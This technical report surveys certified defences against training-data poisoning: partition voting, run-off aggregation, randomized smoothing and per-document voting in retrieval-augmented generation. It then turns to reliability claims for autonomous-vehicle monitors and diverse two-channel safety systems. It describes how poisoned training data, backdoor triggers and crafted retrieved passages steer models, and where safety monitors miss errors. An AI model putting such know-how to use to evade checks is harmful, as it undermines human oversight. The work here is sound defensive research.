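Early evidence that voting helps with bad training data comes from research on accidental faults. In *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data* (2021), Chan, Narayanan and colleagues deliberately mislabelled, duplicated or deleted a random share of the images in three public collections: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. They then trained seven different network designs on the same damaged data, took a majority vote, and repeated each setup 20 times. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly.

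| Training data | CIFAR-10, vote | CIFAR-10, best network | Traffic signs, vote | Traffic signs, best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.3 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 94.7 |
| 30% duplicated | 86.9 | 84.6 | 92.0 | 93.2 |
| 30% deleted | 82.0 | 79.4 | 88.3 | 86.4 |
| 30% mislabelled | 79.9 | 72.7 | 91.6 | 89.0 |

The best single network outperformed the majority vote on clean data. With 30% of the labels wrong, the vote did better by 7.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on traffic signs. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because a designer may not know in advance which network will perform best on damaged data, and it was not always the one that was most accurate on clean data.

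Chan and colleagues also report their own resilience measure, which is biased in the vote's favor. For a single network, it covers every test image that the network classified correctly after clean training, but for the vote it covers only the easier images that all seven networks had classified correctly.

They found that going from three networks to five helped more than going from five to seven, partly because each added network was less resilient than those already chosen. They measured the improvement by how much more the networks disagreed when the majority vote was wrong than when it was right, not by accuracy, so the result is more about detecting errors than avoiding them.

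One example shows why random faults are relatively easy to outvote. With 30% of the labels wrong, one of the seven networks mistook a 70 km/h sign for a right-hand curve, but four still recognised it. With half of the labels wrong, four networks failed, but they gave different wrong answers, so a voter could have detected the disagreement. Random mislabelling spreads the false labels over 42 wrong classes, whereas an attacker would steer them all towards one. Since all seven networks learned from the same data, each false label would affect all of them.

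### One poisoned example, one vote

Deliberately corrupting training data is called poisoning. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit its effect by making sure that each training example reaches only one model:

1. A fixed function turns each training example into a number. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
2. The remainder after dividing this number by *k* decides which of *k* separate parts the example goes into.
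3. They train one model on each part.
4. For a new input, each model votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins.

The function in step 1 must depend only on the example itself. If the software assigned examples to the parts in turn, an attacker could insert one at the front and shift all the others into different parts. Training must also be repeatable, so that a model changes only if its own part of the data changes. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part and fix the random numbers used in training.

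The bound follows from counting votes. Let *n*₁ be the number of votes for the winning class and *n*₂ the number for the runner-up. If the attacker inserts or removes one example, only one part changes, so at most one model changes its vote. At worst, that model switches from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After *r* insertions or removals, the gap is still at least

*n*₁ − *n*₂ − 2*r*

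The winner cannot lose while this is above zero. If it is exactly zero there is a tie, which a fixed rule resolves. The largest number of changes that certainly cannot alter the result is therefore

*r* = ⌊(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*)/2⌋

where *t* is 1 if the tie rule favours the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 250 models vote on a traffic sign, with 150 for "stop", 60 for "give way" and 40 for other signs. The gap is 90, so inserting 45 poisoned examples could at worst tie the vote at 105 each. The result therefore withstands 45 inserted examples if ties go to "stop" and 44 if they go to "give way". It withstands only 22 altered examples, because altering an example counts as two changes: removing the original and inserting a new version that may land in a different part.

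The proof holds however the attacker chooses the examples, even if the attacker knows the data, the models and the voting rule. It also applies to each input separately, so a system can compute the bound for each traffic sign at runtime and treat a narrow vote as an alarm.

### The price in accuracy

The largest bound that *k* models can give is about *k*/2, so using more models allows a larger bound, but each model then learns from less data. Levine and Feizi's results show how quickly accuracy falls as a result. In the table, the certified median is the number of insertions and removals that the vote can provably withstand while still answering correctly on at least half of the test images.

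| Data | Models (*k*) | One model's accuracy | Accuracy of the vote | Certified median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

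When 3,000 models voted on digits, the vote was right on 93.4% of images, although each model learned from only about 20 images and was wrong half the time. On CIFAR-10, which is much harder, a vote of 50 models was right on only 70.2% of images, while Chan and colleagues' single networks, trained on all the data, were right on 85% to 93%. In return, half of the images had a guarantee against nine changes to the training set of 50,000. With 1,000 models, the vote was wrong on more than half of the images, so there was no median guarantee to report.

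Splitting the data is especially bad for rare cases. If a training set with 100 pictures of people in padded coats is split among 50 detectors, each detector gets two of those pictures on average. Most of the detectors may then fail to learn what a single detector could have learned from all 100. This defence against poisoning can therefore cause many detectors to make the same error, so that the vote fails even without an attacker.

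The loss is much smaller if the attacker can change only the labels. Each model can then train on all the images without their labels, and use only the labels from its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this variant was right on 89.0% of images, and half of the images had a guarantee against 392 changed labels. But the designer has to trust every image in the training data.

### Getting more from the same votes

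Later methods changed how training examples are assigned to models and how votes are counted. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets each example appear in several overlapping training sets. Rezaei and colleagues instead hold two rounds of voting. The two classes with the most votes in the first round go to a run-off, where every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

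Suppose 50 models cast 20 votes for "stop", 14 for "give way" and 16 for other signs. The gap of six between the top two gives a bound of three changes, ties aside. If 11 of the 16 models that chose other signs prefer "stop" in the run-off, the count becomes 31 to 19, and the gap of 12 could give a bound of six. The proof must also rule out first-round attacks that need fewer changes, such as pushing "stop" out of the top two or bringing in a stronger opponent.

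Rezaei and colleagues' best version also trains *d* networks on each part and averages their scores. For 50 parts, the table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each method provably gets right after a given number of changes.

| Method | 5 changes | 10 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping sets, *d* = 16 | 60.6 | 48.9 | 19.9 |
| Run-off, *d* = 16 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 27.5 |
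| Overlapping sets, *d* = 32 | 61.3 | 50.3 | 19.9 |
| Run-off, *d* = 32 | 66.0 | 61.5 | 47.6 |

The result in the last row is surprisingly good. Averaging 32 networks instead of 16 raised the run-off's result at 20 changes (0.04% of the training set) by 20 percentage points, but on traffic signs the same doubling added at most 0.4 points. Until someone reproduces the jump, the results for *d* = 16 are probably the safer guide.

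In 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues still regarded splitting the data as the best certified defence against general poisoning. Their improvement applies to attacks that change labels. The usual proof assumes that a single false label can flip a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. They instead calculate how many false labels each model can withstand, then find the fewest an attacker would need to change the result. On CIFAR-10, the median number of false labels withstood was up to 26.5% higher for ten models analysed this way than for 1,000 models under the usual assumption. The main results are for an idealised network of infinite width, so they do not apply directly to the detectors in a car.

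*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the best learning method needs *n* clean examples to get an input right, then no defence can tolerate more than roughly *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*. The conjecture has been proved only for particular cases. If it holds in general, splitting the data is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and the way to improve it is to find models that learn from fewer examples. Varying the training images more, for instance, roughly doubled the size of attack tolerated on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

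Some data are too sparse to split into many parts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) deals with networks of linked items, where labels and links are scarce. When an attacker could poison both, the method could use only about ten parts and gave almost no guarantee against even one poisoned label or link.

Computing time is less of an obstacle in training than in use. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) made each network narrower as they split the training data into more parts. On 1.28 million small photographs, 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours to train in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide network. Classifying 50,000 images took the 16 networks 78 seconds and the wide network 14 seconds.

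Language models need a further step because they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and one changed token affects all that follow. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) distinguish a guarantee that the text will not change at all from a guarantee that it will not become one particular harmful text. If 100 models split their votes 60, 25 and 15 over three tokens, changing 18 votes is enough to make the second token win, but a harmful token that starts with no votes would need 31 changed votes. They certified an assistant's choice of software tools against changes to up to 0.5% of its training data. In tests with real attacks, splitting and voting cut the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. They call the delay in producing each answer an open problem.

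### Voting over noisy copies of one input

Splitting the training data does not protect against an attacker who changes the image in front of the camera. Randomized smoothing defends against this attack with a single network. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and takes a vote among the network's answers.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard version in 2019. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel value. Let *p_A* be the probability that the network gives the winning class for a noisy copy, and *p_B* the probability of the runner-up. The vote cannot change if the attacker's alteration is smaller than

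*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) − Φ⁻¹(*p_B*))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

The formula works because an alteration that is small compared with the noise barely changes the distribution of noisy copies. At worst, an alteration of size *δ* lowers the winner's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) − *δ*/*σ*) and raises the runner-up's to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p_B*) + *δ*/*σ*). Setting the two equal and solving for *δ* gives *R*.

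If pixel values run from 0 to 1, *σ* = 0.5, *p_A* = 0.9 and *p_B* = 0.1, then *R* is about 0.64. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each of their three colour values by 0.5 has a size of 17.3, which is about 27 times *R*, so the guarantee does not cover it. More noise would increase *R* if the probabilities stayed the same, but it also makes the image harder to recognise, which lowers *p_A*.

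The system can only estimate these probabilities from a sample. If the network gives the same answer for all of 1,000 noisy copies, *p_A* is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which limits *R* to about 1.23 in this example. For a camera that takes ten images a second, the network would have to run 10,000 times a second.

Other kinds of noise protect against other alterations. Levine and Feizi describe their earlier method, which hides most pixels at random in each copy. On ImageNet, it certified the median image against any change to 16 pixels, compared with one pixel for a previous method.

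Researchers have also applied smoothing to training data, with less success. Levine and Feizi cite a method that adds noise to a set of 13,007 digit images. Its largest reported guarantee covered a total alteration of size 2 across the entire set. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) combines noise with random subsets of the data and trains 10,000 models for digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

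### Answering from one document at a time

A language model can also receive bad data while it is in use. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) cites evidence that a few deliberately crafted passages can steer the answer. *RAGStress* (2026) tested five models on four kinds of corrupted documents at three levels of severity. All five were almost always right with clean documents, but their accuracy differed widely with corrupted ones, and moderate contradictions could do more damage than obvious ones.

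If all the documents are in one prompt, a single malicious one can affect how the model reads the rest. Alternatively, the model can answer the question once for each document, without seeing the others, and a voter can combine the answers. Each document then has one vote, so the earlier bound applies. If seven of eight documents lead to one answer and one to another, an attacker has to replace three of the seven to force a tie.

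Ghitu and Wicker describe two methods that Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024 for combining longer answers. One collects keywords that appear in many of the separate answers and asks the model to write a final answer from them. The other averages the model's next-token probabilities across the documents and outputs a token only if its lead is large enough. Each document's probabilities add up to 1, so replacing one of eight documents can change the lead of one token over another by at most 2/8, or 0.25.

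Processing each document in isolation works less well when the answer depends on combining facts from different documents. *PRA-RAG* (2026) compromises by using random groups of three texts drawn from the eight that the search returns. Its default test has one poisoned text among the eight, which would appear in 37.5% of all possible groups. With two poisoned texts, 64% of the groups would contain at least one. Larger groups let the model combine more facts but also give each poisoned text more influence.

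These bounds apply to the number of poisoned documents that the search returns, not the number in the whole collection. One of the collections used for *PRA-RAG* contains 5.2 million texts. An attacker who adds five texts to it and gets the search to rank all five in the top eight for a question controls the majority for that question. *RAGStress* lists robust ways of combining documents among the defences that still need testing under controlled conditions.

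### Errors and attacks outside the bounds

The bound guarantees that the vote will not change, even if the vote is wrong. If all 250 models miss the woman in the padded coat, the bound certifies their wrong answer against about 125 poisoned examples. Published figures for certified accuracy exclude such cases by checking each answer against the test image's correct label, which isn't available for what a car sees on the road.

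Each proof also covers only one type of fault. Splitting the training data does not protect against a sticker on a sign, nor does smoothing protect against poisoned data. Some attacks combine the two by poisoning the training data so that a certain pattern in a later image triggers an error. Wang and Feizi point out that the bound for split data covers such attacks only if the pattern has no effect on models trained on clean data.

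A single poisoned example can corrupt more than one vote if the models share a pretrained network. Developers often adapt such a network because training from scratch takes far more data. If an attacker has poisoned it, all *k* models inherit the damage, however carefully the developers split their own data. Ghitu and Wicker's guarantee covers only the data used to adapt a language model, not the data used to pretrain it. Reloading the models from protected memory would only restore the poisoned versions.

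Finally, an attacker who controls the voter can report a false result without changing any votes, however many models are honest. But votes for a class are simple to count, so if each model signs its vote cryptographically, the planner can check the signatures and repeat the count. The attacker would then have to compromise the planner as well, or steal the keys of enough models to change the result.

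## How much safety can be claimed

The proofs against poisoned data only count votes, so they don't depend on how often a detector is wrong. A safety claim for ordinary driving does. Let a demand be one occasion on which a pedestrian is in the car's path. Let *p* be the probability that the detector makes a dangerous error on a demand, and *c* the monitor's coverage, the share of exactly those errors that it catches in time. If the fallback always works,

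P(undetected dangerous error) = *p*(1 − *c*)

If the component errs on 1% of demands (*p* = 1%) and the target is one undetected error in a million demands, the monitor may miss only one error in 10,000, so its coverage has to be 99.99%. A monitor with 80% coverage would leave one undetected error in 500 demands. The three runway monitors together caught about half of the detector's errors.

### Showing that coverage is high enough

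Suppose engineers collect *n* independent errors of the detector and the monitor catches all of them. If its true coverage were only 99.99%, this would happen with probability 0.9999ⁿ. To claim at least 99.99% with 95% confidence, they need that probability to be 5% or less:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

If the monitor misses a single error, they need about 47,000. As before, ten images of the same pedestrian count as only one error.

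A detector that is wrong on 1% of demands makes 30,000 errors in three million demands. Testing the detector and monitor together as one system would take just as long, since three million demands without an undetected error support a rate of one in a million with the same confidence. Testing the monitor alone takes 3/(1 − *c*) errors, and each error takes 1/*p* demands to collect, so the total is three divided by the target rate, whatever *p* and *c* are. A detector ten times as good would need a monitor with only 99.9% coverage, tested on 3,000 errors, but collecting those errors would still take three million demands.

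Measuring *p* and *c* separately therefore saves work only if engineers can collect errors faster than they occur on the road, for example in simulation or by deliberately driving in bad weather. The collection must then have the same mix of errors as real driving, or the measured coverage will be wrong, as it is with artificial errors.

### How long a failure-free test has to last

The same reasoning applies to time. If a system fails at a constant rate *r* per hour, the probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*rt*). This probability falls to 5% at *t* ≈ 3/*r*.

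| Rate to be shown | Failure-free hours | One car driving non-stop | 1,000 cars driving non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies this to aircraft. If the software handles ten inputs a second, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight allows about three failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. At that rate, engineers testing 10,000 copies at once could expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

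Butler and Finelli also checked whether "reliability growth" models, which extrapolate from the faults already found and fixed, could shorten the testing. One program still failed on 0.077% of inputs after six fixes. According to the fitted trend, it would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. The test time is manageable only for systems that receive very few inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second and the system receives one input a day in use, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A system that receives ten camera images a second would take far longer to test.

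Voting does not avoid the limit. A two-of-three vote can fail less than once in a billion hours only if every pair of versions fails together less often than that, and engineers have to establish that this is so. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, a pair would fail together roughly once in ten billion hours. If a pair actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

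Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much an observer should believe after a test without failures. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that a system survives another *t* hours after *t*₀ failure-free hours is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 but only about one chance in 1,000 of another million. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours has to be nearly that confident before testing starts.

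That belief needs some other basis, and Littlewood and Strigini found the usual ones weak. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it will succeed next time, so after ten successes the chance of failure is still one in twelve. A proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

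Revisiting their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out that engineers can now use computers to simulate very long tests, so the main doubts are whether the simulator is realistic and whether the procedure for judging each output is correct. Both doubts are serious for a pedestrian detector. A simulated padded coat has to confuse the network as often as a real one does, and a few wrong labels in three million are enough to hide the errors that matter. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed limits that other writers have attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The level of safety that engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence they can collect.

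### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two channels, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might contain no design faults.

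Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, show how to use that possibility. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let *p_A* be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and *p_B* the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = *p_A* × *p_B*

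The inequality holds because B can fail only if it is imperfect. The bound is conservative because it assumes that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The two probabilities can be multiplied because B's perfection is a fixed property of its design, so learning that B has a fault somewhere does not change the probability that A will fail on this particular demand.

The probability that channels A and B both fail on a demand is at most the probability that A fails multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. Two failure probabilities could not be multiplied this way, because the channels may tend to fail on the same inputs. But whether B is perfect does not vary from one input to the next, so the covariance between the channels drops out. If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the bound is one in 100,000.

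That number averages a 99% chance that the pair never fails with a 1% chance that it fails as often as A alone, once in 1,000 demands. Every car in a fleet has the same B, so either all of them are protected or all of them may have the fault. A regulator who accepts the average should know that the failure rate in the bad case is a hundred times higher.

### Objections to the bound

The proof takes *p_A* and *p_B* as known, but assessors have to estimate them, and one piece of evidence can change both estimates. If channel A fails a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, B's developers may have misunderstood them too. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues accept that the bound deals with dependence between the channels' failures, but say that an assessor's beliefs about *p_A* and *p_B* remain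 dependent.

Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability *C* that some shared problem defeats both channels completely. The bound becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p_A* × *p_B*

They suggest *C* = 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value. With the earlier figures for A and B, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels until *p_A* and *p_B* are each 10⁻⁴ reduces their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total stays just above 10⁻⁵. Further work on the channels would then barely lower the total unless the assessors can also justify a smaller *C*.

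They also describe an alternative by Littlewood and Povyakalo, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that *p_A* is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *p_B* is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the pair's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. The two beliefs need not be independent, but 15% is a lot of doubt about a claim that failure is so unlikely.

A sceptic might still argue that the demands on which A keeps failing are hard, so B is more likely to have a fault there too. Littlewood and Rushby reply that the evidence for B should cover every demand equally, as a machine-checked proof would. This reply is convincing if the proof covers the whole channel, but if it covers only the software, the demands that are hard for A may well be hard for B's sensor too.

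The value of *p_B* is the weakest point. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible but admit that nobody has experience in estimating them. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes estimating *p_B* from operating experience with earlier, similar systems. The formula for an observer with no prior opinion requires 98 perfect predecessors and no imperfect ones to bring *p_B* down to 1%. A lower figure requires either far more perfect predecessors or strong evidence from proofs.

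### A monitor can be perfect and still be wrong

At Sizewell B, each channel can shut down the reactor by itself. In a monitored system, one channel operates the system and the other only raises alarms. Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar bound for this arrangement. The rate of undetected failures is at most the operating channel's failure rate times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus an allowance for shared parts such as sensors. However, "perfect" applies only to the property that the monitor was designed to check.

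American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, stalled repeatedly on 12 May 1997. An onboard monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data bus had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor had the bus reset, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor did what its designers had specified, so proving that its code met the specification would not have prevented the reset.

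On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 lost power from two engines over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel pumps could not send its commands. A separate unit warned of the low fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore that warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that this condition was meant to prevent false alarms. They would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight.

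How well a property matches the danger varies from one demand to another, so Littlewood and Rushby treat it as a matter of reliability, not perfection. For the car, let *q* be the share of the detector's dangerous errors on which the monitored property gives no warning. An error then goes undetected only if the property gives no warning or the monitor is imperfect, so

P(undetected dangerous error) ≤ *p_A* × (*q* + *p_B*)

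With the invented values used earlier, the lidar layer is certain to detect a person lying in the road, 0.3 m high, only within 10 m, but the car needs 23.25 m to stop. If 2% of the detector's errors involve people lying down, the designer can't claim more than 98% coverage, even if the software has no faults. People lying down may make up a much larger share of the detector's errors than of pedestrians, because training sets contain few pictures of them.

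If *p_A* = 1%, meeting the target of one in a million requires *q* + *p_B* to be at most one in 10,000. Unless a physical argument shows that *q* is that small, the designer has to measure it on the detector's real errors, which again means collecting 30,000 of them.

### Where learned components fit

The proof allows channel A to be any kind of system, including a neural network, provided that engineers can estimate its failure probability. Littlewood and Rushby think that testing can support values down to about one in 10,000, which by the rule of three takes 30,000 failure-free demands. The test demands have to be representative of those in use, and the engineers need a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

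For channel B, however, Littlewood and Rushby say that a single failure in testing destroys the claim of perfection, and the channel then has to be replaced entirely. Every statistical monitor whose coverage this report has given missed errors in its tests. For such a monitor *p_B* is 1 and the bound is *p_A*, so adding the monitor does not lower the bound. A second neural network has the same problem because, even if it made no mistakes in a test, nobody could prove it perfect without a specification of a pedestrian. These monitors may still catch many errors, but a designer can claim only their measured coverage.

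A verified rule monitor fits the argument much better. The code that compares the distance to an obstacle with the switching distance is short enough to prove correct, and it can get the obstacle distance from a conventional lidar algorithm. The main remaining doubts are about *q* and the shared hardware.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) reach a similar division from a more general principle. Classical assurance requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. In *Models Are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), they identify the problem as the vehicle's model of its surroundings, which has to be accurate. A learned perception system builds that model, and nobody can assure its accuracy. They therefore rely on guards and several layers of defence.

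In the position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) object that attention has moved from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". Their advice to focus on safe use is practical for emergency braking before any solid object, but a guard that has to distinguish a pedestrian from a drifting plastic bag probably needs learned perception itself, and then its coverage again has to be measured.

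### A better controller with a less effective monitor

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, argue that a monitor's coverage, the share of the controller's errors it catches, depends on which errors the controller makes. They therefore call it an "illusory" solution for engineers to measure coverage once, re-estimate only the controller's error rate after each product update, and multiply that rate by the share of errors the monitor misses. They used the driving simulator CARLA to test how much coverage can change.

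Their controller was a single neural network that learned to drive by reinforcement learning. The monitor used no machine learning. It tracked obstacles with lidar, estimated their relative speed and braked if the car came too close. The experiment went as follows:

1. The researchers saved the controller at five stages of training.
2. They defined 150 trips, four traffic conditions and four random variations of each, which gave 2,400 test runs for every version of the controller.
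3. They first ran each test without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived.
4. They replayed the recorded run with the monitor and let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash.
5. They counted the share of crashes that the monitor prevented as its coverage.

Replaying the run exposed the car to the same hazard again. It also meant the monitor could prevent crashes but not cause any, so the results exclude harm from needless braking.

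The table compares the second and fifth versions, which had the lowest crash rates without the monitor. Each cell gives the values before and after the extra training, with crashes counted per kilometre.

| Traffic | Crashes, controller alone | Monitor's coverage | Crashes with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
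| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In all four conditions, the extra training made the controller safer on its own but made the vehicle with its monitor less safe. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the controller alone crashed 26% less often, while the vehicle with its monitor crashed 18% more often. Averaged over the four conditions, the monitored vehicle's crash rate rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. An engineer who reused the old coverage figures would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

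Coverage can fall without the vehicle becoming less safe. Suppose a controller makes 90 errors that the monitor always catches and 10 that it never catches. If training removes 80 of the catchable errors and changes nothing else, coverage falls from 90% to 50%, but there are still 10 crashes. The vehicle becomes less safe only if training also adds errors that the monitor can't catch. This happened in the simulation, where crashes that the monitor could not prevent became more frequent per kilometre.

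The drop in coverage is too large to be chance. The rise in the vehicle's crash rate is less certain, because there were at most 600 crashes per version in each traffic condition and the study gives no confidence intervals. An 18% difference in one condition could be chance, but the rate rose in all four, which makes that less likely. The controller was also far worse than any real product, and all five versions came from one course of training. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. They ask whether training the controller on the monitor's alarms would make the effect worse. That seems plausible, since the controller would learn to avoid the situations that the monitor recognises.

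### What an update does to the claim

An update keeps the car at least as safe only if

*p*_new × (1 − *c*_new) ≤ *p*_old × (1 − *c*_old)

In the condition with twice the vehicles, the controller improved enough to offset a fall in the monitor's coverage from 75% to 66%, but coverage fell to 60%. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to assess the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned part. Checking the monitor against stored errors from the old version is not enough, because the new version may make different ones.

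A full reassessment can take longer than the interval between updates. Suppose each of 10,000 cars drives for an hour a day and has one demand per hour. Collecting three million demands takes 300 days. A manufacturer that retrains its detector every month would never finish testing one version on the road before releasing the next, and combining the evidence from different months would assume that no update made anything worse. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that even an ordinary bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that only long failure-free running gives confidence that it hasn't. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so there is even less reason to apply evidence from the old version to the new one.

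If a monitor is perfect with respect to its property, it stays perfect when the detector changes, so engineers can keep *p_B* and re-estimate *p_A*. They also have to check *q*, because retraining can change which errors the property fails to reveal. The lidar monitor in the simulation also used conventional software, but it missed at least a quarter of the crashes with every version, so engineers could not have claimed it was perfect.

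Engineers can reduce the cost of updating a detector by running the new version on stored, labelled recordings. These count as fresh demands only if nobody used them for training and they still represent the roads where the cars drive. Recordings are less useful for testing a planner, because a different steering command would have changed what the camera saw afterwards. A manufacturer can also run the new detector in customers' cars without giving it control and have people label the scenes where it disagrees with the old one. This finds many of the errors that the update adds or removes, but not scenes in which both versions miss the same pedestrian, so counting only errors found this way would underestimate *p*.

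## How aircraft and vehicles combine the two designs

When a monitor rejects the detector's list, the car is left without one, and a vote cannot remove a mistake that most of the versions share. Designers can combine a monitor with a vote, so that the vote handles mistakes made by a single version and the separate check catches some of the shared ones.

### Pairs, standby pairs and checked votes

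Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki (2026), in *SafeDSE*, present a tool that picks an arrangement for each function of an embedded computer and decides which processor core runs each part. They call the component the doer and its monitor the checker. Their catalogue lists the faults that each arrangement covers and the safety integrity levels (SILs) it suits. SILs come from IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, and run from 1 to 4, with the strictest requirements at 4. These are the main entries:

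| Arrangement | Random hardware faults | Systematic faults | SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doer and checker on one core | No | Yes | 1–2 |
| Doer and checker on two cores | Yes | No | 1–2 |
| Doer and checker on two types of core | Yes | Yes | 1–2 |
| Doer with two stricter checkers | Yes | Yes | 3–4 |
| Two channels that must agree | Yes | Yes | 3–4 |
| Two such pairs, one on standby | Yes | No | 3–4 |
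| Three versions and a voter | Yes | Yes | 3–4 |

The first two arrangements have the same parts. A checker on the doer's own core stops working when that core fails, so it has to move to another core to cover hardware faults. Once it moves, the catalogue no longer lists the pair as covering systematic faults. This seems to be only a change in how the catalogue classifies the pair, since the checker's algorithm differs from the doer's as much as before.

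In the standby arrangement, the two channels of a pair do the same job and compare results. If they disagree, the pair stops sending output and the second pair takes over. This suits a fail-operational system, such as a car on a motorway, because the function survives the loss of a whole pair. But if all four channels run the same pedestrian detector, and that detector misses a woman in a padded coat, all four channels miss her. The first pair's results still match, so the standby pair never takes over. A designer could instead build each pair from a detector and a monitor, and give the second pair a different sensor. The car would then switch to the second pair only if the first monitor raised an alarm.

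In Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki's catalogue, a "yes" for systematic faults covers only faults that differ between types of core and their software tools, or between algorithms. It excludes design faults that reappear in every implementation, because tolerating those would require separate development teams or methods. Three detectors trained on the same summer photographs can therefore get a "yes" by running on three types of core and still all miss the same pedestrian.

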